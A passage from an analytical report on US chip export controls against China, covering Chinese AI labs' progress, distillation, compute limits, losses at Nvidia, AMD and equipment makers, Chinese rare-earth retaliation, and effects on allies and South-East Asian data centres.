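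Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 model, which has 27 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop, illustrates the access effect. In August it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point below a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). Within months, a level of ability that had needed a rack of AI chips was available to anyone with such a laptop. By then, the best American models already scored several points higher.

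Chip controls can therefore delay Chinese developers in reaching a particular capability, but are unlikely to stop them from reaching it. The argument of Pilz and colleagues also depends on the leaders learning about new methods. If DeepSeek kept an important method secret, it could gain on American laboratories until they found it too. Extra performance also stops being useful in some tasks, such as translating invoices, once a model does them perfectly.

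### Distillation, talent, money and open research

Distillation is the hardest of the other causes to separate from compute. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, or has the stronger model grade its model's work. Either method saves much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer had to pay for. Because distillation narrows the gap between the models, a small gap doesn't prove that compute is unimportant.

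Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek's models were among China's best, so it either got similar data elsewhere or needed less of it. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its figures cover only the traffic it detected.

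Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks distillation clearly explains part of Kimi K3's performance, but nowhere near all. In *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* he points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, and that a model that large should be good. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is weak at hacking. A plausible reason is that public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, so a Chinese developer has few good answers to copy.

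tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from America, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. If American developers slowed down, the second part would slow down too. The present gap is thus a poor guide to how fast China could advance alone. Nobody has yet measured the two parts well, and blocking distillation for a year would tell us more than another benchmark.

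Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers, and they share much of their work. When DeepSeek publishes a method, Moonshot and Alibaba can use it within weeks. American laboratories can use it too, but they publish much less of their own research. Open publication should therefore help Chinese laboratories keep up with one another more than it helps them overtake American ones.

American companies would have had much more compute than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they spend more. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion for cloud computing and AI over three years, while Amazon planned to invest around $100 billion in 2025 alone. The controls may explain part of that gap, though, since Alibaba might have budgeted more if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

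### Did scarcity force Chinese developers to be efficient?

Some critics say the controls made Chinese AI stronger by forcing developers to use computing power more efficiently. They usually cite DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek says training the model took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips.

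Most of V3's compute savings came from its "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each fragment of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so training took about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic that a conventional model of that size would need. DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the data the model stores about earlier text, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

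American export controls can explain only some of these choices. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, and any company wants cheaper training. The clearest response to the controls was how DeepSeek dealt with the H800's slower links in V3. It limited how many machines each fragment of text could be sent to and reserved part of every chip to manage the traffic. This was impressive engineering, but it mostly recovered performance that an H100 would have provided without it.

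A study of research publications gives the claim broader support. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of saving compute, relative to American researchers. It also found that Chinese developers copied open-source AI projects more often around major American policy announcements. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones.

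Jin and colleagues present these findings as associations, and the release of ChatGPT could also explain them. OpenAI released it less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese companies then had to catch up with less money and experience. That would have encouraged them to look for cheaper methods even if chips had been plentiful. More research on efficiency also doesn't show that Chinese AI gained overall, because the researchers may have given up other work to do it.

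Chinese developers mostly describe the shortage as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These statements may partly be excuses or appeals for state support.

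DeepSeek says in its technical report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company trained it with less compute. Test results fit that explanation. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) asked models factual questions and subtracted points for wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored −10, two other leading Chinese models scored 4 and 6, and the three American models in the comparison scored between 20 and 33. Better engineering can reduce the compute needed for reasoning, but a model still has to process and store an enormous number of facts.

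The chip shortage probably sped up the development of some useful methods. But the controls would have helped China overall only if those methods were worth more than the chips it couldn't get, and DeepSeek could have used most of the same methods with more chips.

### Serving users, running agents and military use

A developer trains a model once but needs compute every time someone uses it. A compute shortage can therefore limit how much a country uses its best model, even if it barely weakens the model itself. A country with a seventh of another's compute can run about a seventh as many copies of an equally demanding model, however well the model is trained.

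Prices offer some evidence, though companies may sell below cost. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, and Fable 5 cost $2.75. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Some Chinese models get good scores by taking more steps. Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task on one test of office work, compared with 14 for its predecessor. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max uses 35 percent fewer tokens (fragments of text) than its predecessor and costs about 60 percent less per task.

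None of these figures measures how many users Chinese companies have to turn away, and companies rarely publish how much demand they fail to meet. DeepSeek's restrictions on new customers in early 2025 suggest a real shortage, but the idle chips in badly run Chinese data centres suggest that some of it comes from poor allocation.

Compute could become more important as laboratories run many agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Huxiu reports that the average OpenAI researcher now gets 5.7 working days of agent labour each day, up from 0.5. If agents speed up research, a laboratory that can run only a few will improve its models more slowly and fall further behind. There are no comparable figures for Chinese laboratories, so this is still mainly a prediction.

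A shortage of chips can matter more when a model is weaker, because the model needs more attempts to succeed. In the hacking tests, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. If K3's attempts are independent and its true success rate is 10 percent, an attacker would need nine to twelve attempts with K3, and therefore many times the compute, to have the same chance of success as one attempt with either American model. That estimate is based on a single success in ten attempts, and a real defender might notice the failures. Extra attempts may also be useless for the browser flaws, where K3 never fully succeeded.

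The public evidence on military use consists mostly of purchasing records, which show what Chinese institutions wanted but not how well their systems work. Many military tasks, such as recognising a vehicle in drone video, need only a small model, and even a large model needs few chips if it has few users. If the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes were H100s, they would have enough memory to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 at 8 bits each. A national shortage of compute would hardly affect an installation of that size, but it would matter much more to an army that wanted to run thousands of agents at once or train a leading model of its own.

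## What the controls cost American and allied companies

Some of the companies that lost Chinese customers because of the controls are among the fastest-growing in the world, so the losses don't show up in their total revenue. The losses are easiest to measure where one decision stopped sales of one product.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so it had few other uses for its stock and supply contracts when the US government told it on 9 April 2025 that the chip needed an export licence. It took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, according to Converge Digest. Together, the actual and expected lost sales come to $10.5 billion in under four months, or about a tenth of what Nvidia would otherwise have sold in those two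 quarters. Adding the charge would count some of the loss twice, because the lost sales would have paid for much of the same stock.

Few Chinese orders came back after Washington lifted the ban. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, which VectorShift's summary of the company's investor call attributes to geopolitics and Chinese competition. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then, so the American controls did not cause all of the later loss.

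China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen by more than half, according to the company accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*:

| Year to January | Sales to customers based in China ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20 percent |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19 percent |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9 percent |

Most of the fall in China's share of Nvidia's revenue in the last year came from growth elsewhere. If sales to Chinese customers had stayed at $25 billion, their share would still have dropped to about 11 percent. The figures also depend on Nvidia's method of assigning sales to countries, which now uses the location of the direct customer's headquarters instead of the shipping destination (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026). A Chinese company's purchase through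 a Taiwanese server maker would therefore count as a Taiwanese sale. By billing address, China accounted for $2.8 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), or 6 percent of the total.

Nvidia has since grown so much that the H20 losses look small. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and about $362 billion over four quarters. Licensed sales of older Hopper chips to China brought in $2.4 billion that quarter, before Nvidia stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

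After the H20 ban, Nvidia lowered the highest revenue goal in its executive bonus scheme for the year to January 2026 from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag. The change is another indication of how much the company thought it might lose. Nvidia ended up beating the original goal by $26 billion. It might have earned more with the Chinese market open, but only if it could have made more chips.

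AMD's loss was smaller in dollars but similar as a share of revenue. It told investors in 2025 that the licence requirement for its MI308 chip would cost about $1.5 billion in sales that year, or 6 percent of its 2024 revenue, and it wrote off about $800 million of inventory. It recovered part of the loss after Washington granted licences, and sold about $390 million of the chips to China in the last quarter of 2025.

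### Why sales of chipmaking machines rose first

Makers of chipmaking equipment expected to lose sales as soon as the controls began. In October 2022 Lam Research warned that the new rule would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Yet in the year to June 2024 China provided 42 percent of Lam's revenue, up from 26 percent a year earlier.

Lam's competitors all increased their sales to China too as the controls tightened, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which the RAND Corporation funded. The paper followed Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. For the three American companies, sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024.

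The most likely reason is that Chinese factories bought machines early because they expected tighter rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory needs 20 machines a year but expects a ban from the third year:

| Machines bought | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Ban from year 3 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70 |

After two years the supplier has sold 30 more machines than it would have without the ban, but after five years it has sold 30 fewer. CSIS's figures end in 2024, when the stockpiling was near its peak, so they can't show how large the later loss will be. In July 2024 the head of ASML was already saying that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they "digest" their earlier purchases. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024, then fell to 33 percent in 2025.

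CSIS argues that the controls mostly moved demand for advanced chipmaking machines to other countries. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts that the company forecasts sales from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever factories process them. If SMIC can't make an AI chip, TSMC will need more machines to make it. The argument is persuasive for ASML, which has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet machines. It is less persuasive for Applied Materials and Lam, because the Chinese companies Naura and AMEC sell machines that do some of the same work for older kinds of chips. When a Chinese factory buys from Naura instead, Applied Materials or Lam loses the sale without gaining one in Taiwan.

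Fear of the controls has also cost American companies sales that were still legal. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its production, although no significant US control applied to YMTC at the time.

American equipment makers also moved production abroad. In 2016 their sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States, and by 2024 they were 3.1 times. People in the industry told CSIS that companies first moved production to avoid controls that covered only goods leaving the United States. The companies kept the sales, so most of the cost of the move fell on American workers.

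### Suppliers that lost a blacklisted customer

The most detailed study of the costs is by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers 156 American companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on the Entity List or two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent below the level predicted by the wider market. The average loss in market value was $857 million per company, or about $130 billion for all 156.

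The $130 billion total is less reliable than the 2.5 percent figure. An average loss of $857 million at 2.5 percent implies an average company worth $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total. If their shares fell by less than the average because they had many other customers, the total is too high. The total also reflects a change in investors' expectations over a few weeks, some of which may have come from fear of further controls.

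The suppliers' accounts show that the damage lasted longer than a few weeks. Crosignani and colleagues compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their workforce 6.6 percent smaller than they would otherwise have been. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly. Banks gave them smaller loans, for shorter periods and at higher interest rates.

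Suppliers also became wary of Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with these customers than similar companies did, and formed at least 60 percent fewer new relationships in China. They did not find replacement customers in America or allied countries within three years. The blacklisted Chinese companies did better because they found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from other foreign ones.

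The estimated losses of revenue and jobs may be slightly too high, because Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a supplier's shares fell most after a later listing. This tilts the sample towards cases where the first listing hurt the supplier. They report that including the 17 cases gives similar but less precise results.

A bigger limitation is that the study covers the blacklisting of particular companies, such as Huawei, mostly before the AI boom. That makes it weak evidence about a ban on AI chips during a shortage, when Nvidia easily found other buyers. It is better evidence about suppliers of ordinary components, whose other customers already have all they need. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also says that suppliers have not found new buyers, but it takes this from the same study, so it is not separate evidence.

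### Whether research has suffered

Lower sales would matter more to the United States if they led companies to do less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested this on the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, used what executives had told investors to decide which companies the controls had affected. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls:

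| Controls | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | About 30 percent | About 30 percent |
| AI chip and equipment rule, 2022 | 68 percent | 27 percent |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. No executive told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

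Schumacher doesn't conclude that the controls helped. The 2022 rule applied to companies that make AI chips or the machines for them, and these companies gained most from the AI boom, so their research spending might have risen even faster without the controls. He also chose the 30 companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, which excludes any that had done badly enough to drop out. The study is good evidence that research did not collapse, but it can't rule out a moderate loss. Later figures for the largest company are consistent with this. Nvidia (2026) spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier.

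*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, Castro's partly corporate-funded think tank, reached a much gloomier result by simulating a complete loss of the Chinese market. In that case, American chip companies lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, $14 billion in research spending and over 80,000 jobs. These figures cover chips of every kind, most of which the United States still allows companies to sell to China. In the mildest case, American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion, and research spending falls by about $1 billion. Nvidia's H20 losses alone exceeded $7.7 billion, so the effect of the real controls lies somewhere between the two cases.

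The simulation assumes that companies always spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research, and that foreign competitors take every sale the Americans lose. It divides those sales among countries according to their present market shares. As a result, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union gain $62 billion. On those figures, a full ban would mainly move business from America to its allies, which does not fit ITIF's warning that the controls would strengthen Chinese competitors. The split is also doubtful, because the simulation puts American companies' memory chip sales to China at $20 billion, when Micron, the largest American memory maker, had worldwide revenue of only about $25 billion in its 2024 financial year.

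ITIF also expected the whole American chip industry to have about $396 billion in revenue five years later if it kept the Chinese market. Nvidia alone has had $362 billion in revenue over the past four quarters, with very few AI chip sales to China. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue includes complete systems and memory it buys from others. Still, ITIF clearly underestimated how fast the industry would grow elsewhere. That growth doesn't reduce the sales lost in China, which may well be larger than ITIF thought because the Chinese AI market has grown too.

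### How much research the lost sales would have paid for

The argument about research spending comes down to a short sum:

research lost = (sales lost − sales regained from other buyers) × share of revenue spent on research

For Nvidia, a generous figure for lost sales is the $50 billion a year that Huang says the Chinese market is worth. Nvidia spent 8.6 percent of its revenue on research in the year to January 2026, according to the accounts collected in *NVIDIA Corporation*. The result depends mostly on how many of the chips other customers would buy:

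| Share of lost sales regained elsewhere | Research lost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $4.3 billion |
| Half | $2.2 billion |
| 90 percent | $0.4 billion |
| All | Nothing |

During a shortage, the true share is probably near the bottom of the table. In November 2025 Nvidia said its chips for cloud companies were "sold out". Nvidia could even gain by losing a Chinese sale. The H20 used as large a piece of silicon as the H100 but sold for only about $12,000, so Nvidia could earn more by using the same factory capacity to make better chips for other customers.

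The calculation also assumes that research spending rises in step with revenue, but at Nvidia it has risen more slowly. Research spending was 14.2 percent of revenue in the year to January 2024, and has since grown by only about six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses, which include research. Another $50 billion of sales would probably have gone mostly to shareholders and taxes.

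This offset would disappear if chip factories caught up with demand. Nvidia would then have no waiting customers to replace the Chinese ones, and the full $4.3 billion could be at risk. A slump would be worse, because Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion from its suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If American cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts, and an open Chinese market would be very valuable to it.

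Some companies still have no such offset. If an equipment maker spends 12 percent of its revenue on research and loses $1 billion of sales to Naura, it has $120 million less for research.

### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often point to what happened to American satellite makers. In March 1999 the United States began licensing commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons. Congress had ordered the change after two American companies, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. A House committee said this help had benefited China's missile programme. Foreign buyers, including those in allied countries, then needed State Department approval for an American satellite or a European one with American parts.

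The American share of the satellite market fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent by 2008, according to a widely quoted estimate. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, sold satellites it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by American arms-export rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

How much of the decline the rule caused is disputed. American satellite makers boomed in the late 1990s, partly because of new satellite phone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, and orders collapsed in the telecoms crash that followed. European makers were also improving, with help from their governments. Buyers worldwide ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so one contract could move a country's share by five percentage points.

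In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies said the export rules had cost them about $1 billion to $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. That is up to $500 million a year in a world market of well over $10 billion, which would explain a few points of lost share but not 33. The companies had a reason to exaggerate, but they also could not count buyers who had avoided American satellites without ever asking for a price.

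In 2013 Congress allowed most of these satellites to return to ordinary export rules but kept the ban on sales to China. The policy had cost American companies money mainly by requiring licences for sales to friendly countries, where buyers could turn to European suppliers. Nvidia's main competitors outside China are other American companies, so foreign buyers can't easily avoid American AI chips. Applied Materials and Lam are more exposed because they compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron. The precedent is relevant to Nvidia mainly because worldwide licensing, as in the AI Diffusion Rule, would have given foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

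### Compliance and sudden changes

Companies rarely publish what they spend on complying with export rules. A 2007 Commerce Department survey put the compliance costs of American space companies at about $50 million a year, compared with about $600 million in lost sales. The ratio may be different for chip companies, but lost sales are probably the larger cost for them too.

Some of the costs come from satisfying two governments at once. People in the equipment industry told CSIS that Chinese customers were asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains. A Japanese executive said his company would build duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc. Nvidia may face penalties in China for following American rules. According to Game Industry Library, Chinese antitrust officials have made a preliminary finding that Nvidia's sales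 of weakened chips broke the conditions under which they had approved its purchase of the network company Mellanox.

Misunderstanding the rules can cost a company far more than the paperwork does. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives. Seagate had believed the foreign direct product rule did not cover drives it made abroad, but its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei.

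Sudden rule changes cost companies money that a stable rule of the same strictness would not. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is the largest example. The company had built up stock of a chip that was legal to export when it ordered the parts. In October 2025 Applied Materials told investors that BIS's new ownership rule would cut the company's revenue by about $600 million over the next financial year. BIS suspended the rule the following month.

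Even a brief control can hurt a company after it is lifted. In May 2025 Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China, and Synopsys, one of the main suppliers, withdrew its forecast for the year. The ban lasted about five weeks. In September Synopsys reported weak sales of ready-made circuit designs, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. The company blamed the weak sales partly on the disruption of new chip projects in China, and also on trouble at a large manufacturing customer and some of its own decisions.

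## China's countermeasures and the damage to other countries

China is not known to have made any concessions on AI or chips in response to the controls, beyond suspending its own retaliation. This makes the controls a poor bargaining tool so far, though it doesn't mean they have failed as an embargo. Washington, by contrast, eased chip-related controls three times in 2025 in deals over Chinese minerals. It lifted a ban on chip-design software, promised licences for the H20 and suspended the ownership rule.

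### How China has retaliated

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Review of the American memory maker Micron, then a ban on its chips in important infrastructure | Japan announced equipment controls on the day the review began |
| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published equipment controls three days earlier |
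| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; antitrust investigation of Nvidia | US memory and equipment rule, one day before the ban |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them | New US tariffs, two days earlier |
| September 2025 | Trade investigations of American analogue chips and of US chip policy | The Entity List gained 23 Chinese names one day earlier |
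| October 2025 | Licences for more rare earths and for foreign products that contain them; antitrust investigation of Qualcomm | US ownership rule, ten days earlier |

The dates are circumstantial evidence, because governments prepare such measures in advance and choose when to announce them. Still, only the April 2025 licence requirements came straight after a tariff. All the others came with or soon after a step against Chinese technology companies.

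The metal restrictions seem to have done little economic damage. Gallium is used in radar and fast chargers, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium and 60 percent of its refined germanium, but the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese export ban on both would lower American output by only $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Buyers also got around the December 2024 ban, which covered antimony too, much as they get around the American chip controls. In the five months after the ban began, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined.

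The rules of October 2025 went much further. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing had in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes its terms. Trump lowered tariffs, while China paused its rare-earth controls, resumed buying soybeans and promised to act against fentanyl ingredients. Washington also suspended the ownership rule and, according to the White House, China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The April 2025 licence requirements stayed in force, so Beijing can slow shipments again without a new law.

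By Pape's test for sanctions, China's October rules have a better claim to success than any American chip control, because Washington made a significant concession soon after the threat. But the deal also covered tariffs and soybeans, so the rules may not fully explain the concession.

### What the Shenzhen summit left open

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they had already extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was what it would take to extend it further. The summit did not settle that. It brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026), and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal and the chip controls as threats to the détente. Ng reports that earlier meetings in 2026 had produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions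 and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. Both sides made the AI commitment, so it hardly counts as a Chinese concession.

Beijing has so far responded to the November rule on remote access only with statements, judging by press coverage up to early December. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry went further and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). In June, after an earlier tightening of the controls, the commerce ministry had only urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

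The delay is weak evidence that Beijing will do nothing. The truce expires more than five weeks before the rule's February deadline for existing data centres, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China has good reason to save its response for those talks.

### How a rare-earth stoppage reaches factories

China makes over 90 percent of the world's strong permanent magnets. They weaken when hot, so manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two of the elements that have needed export licences since April 2025. An electric car's drive motor typically contains one to two kilograms of these magnets, and a petrol car has dozens of small ones in its steering, brakes and pumps. The magnets are a small part of a car's cost, but carmakers can't finish a car without them.

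Chinese customs figures show how quickly exports of these magnets fell:

| Month in 2025 | Magnet exports (tonnes) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April | 2,626 | −51 percent |
| May | 1,238 | −74 percent |
| June | 3,188 | −38 percent |

Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. In early June the association of European car suppliers said China had approved only about a quarter of its members' licence applications. Exports were back to normal by late summer.

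Such a stoppage affects chip plants more slowly. Their machines use magnets to move wafers precisely, but a plant buys few new machines in a month. Chip plants also need yttrium, another of the seven elements, to protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma. European prices for yttrium oxide rose from under $10 a kilogram at the start of 2025 to over $100 by November. No large chipmaker announced a production stoppage.

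The tariff war caused most of the damage to carmakers. China introduced the licences two days after Trump's tariffs and five days before Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20. Chip disputes may have prolonged the shortage, because Washington warned companies in mid-May against using Huawei's AI chips and stopped sales of chip-design software later that month. The percentages in the table imply a shortfall of about 8,200 tonnes between April and June. Even if chip disputes caused the whole shortfall from mid-May on, they would account for only about 3,700 tonnes, or 45 percent of the total. The true share is probably much smaller, since China was already issuing few licences before mid-May.

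The October rules, by contrast, were largely an answer to export controls, but the truce suspended them before most of their provisions took effect.

### Damage to countries outside the dispute

Other countries suffer from the controls in several ways, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

| Damage | Kind of evidence | Link to the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet shortage of spring 2025 | Measured, in customs data | Minor, since tariffs came first |
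| Cars not built during the Nexperia dispute | Measured, by some carmakers | Partial |
| Delayed loans for Malaysian data centres | Bankers' estimates | Partial, since a smuggling scandal came at the same time |
| Data centres in South-East Asia that will not be built | Forecast | Direct, if it happens |
| Less compute for countries in the second tier | Forecast, for a rule that never applied | Direct |
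| Allies' difficulty in planning | Asserted | Direct |
| Lower prices for older chips | Measured for some products | Asserted |

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in each vehicle. BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the ownership rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong. That plant and other sites in China package about 70 percent of Nexperia's chips. Honda halted production in Mexico and estimated the cost to its annual profit at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion.

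According to court records in Amsterdam, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption from the coming export-control rule. The Dutch government denies acting under American pressure and says the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. The rule was part of the background to the dispute, but the records don't prove that it was the cause.

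### Allies under pressure to follow

Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, because otherwise Chinese factories could have replaced some American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones. Both countries agreed in January 2023 and had their own rules in force by September. In 2024 Washington pressed them to go further and let them know that it could apply the foreign direct product rule to their machines. The December 2024 rule exempted countries with adequate controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands, but left South Korea and Taiwan subject to the American restrictions.

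Allies that align with US export controls risk Chinese retaliation, in addition to the sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron lost. China's 2023 licensing rules for gallium and germanium exports applied to buyers in every country. In 2024, according to press reports, Toyota warned Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals for car production if Japan tightened its equipment controls again.

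Chatham House complains that Washington's changes of course disrupt allies' planning, and links these changes to the growth of "sovereign AI", national programmes to build AI infrastructure at home. It doesn't measure the effect, and many governments would want their own data centres anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a more concrete loss of access, though to models rather than chips. In June 2026 Washington required licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and users in allied countries lost access without warning.

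South Korean and Taiwanese companies with factories in China have depended on American waivers. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes about 40 percent of its main memory in Wuxi. The October 2022 rule would have required them to get a licence for much of the equipment in these plants, but Washington exempted Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, first for a year and later indefinitely. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the two Korean companies' exemptions at the end of the year, and SK Hynix's shares fell by almost 5 percent on the next trading day. BIS expected the change to bring in 1,000 more licence applications a year, and said it intended to let the companies keep their plants running but not expand or modernise them. TSMC also lost its exemption.

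Washington eventually gave the companies annual approvals for 2026, so production continued. The uncertainty still does damage, because a memory plant takes years to pay for itself and its owner can be sure of getting equipment for only one year. Nobody has published an estimate of how much investment this has prevented.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have affected many more countries. It gave 18 allies and partners in a first tier almost unrestricted access to AI chips. Most other countries were in a second tier, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 members of NATO, among them Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. The standard limit for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although small orders did not count and approved companies could get more. The European Commission objected on the day of publication that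 Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". BIS never enforced these limits, so any damage came from companies changing their plans in the meantime.

### The five countries that now need licences

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil exempts companies headquartered in the United States. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, at least when they serve non-Chinese customers. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) cites analysts who fear that projects across South-East Asia will be delayed or cancelled.

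Malaysia has the most to lose. It approved data-centre investments of 385.7 billion ringgit ($92 billion) between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua. Its 117 approved data centres could eventually draw 23.5 gigawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Only about 1.4 gigawatts of that capacity, or 6 percent, is in place, and people in the industry estimate that half of it serves Chinese customers (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

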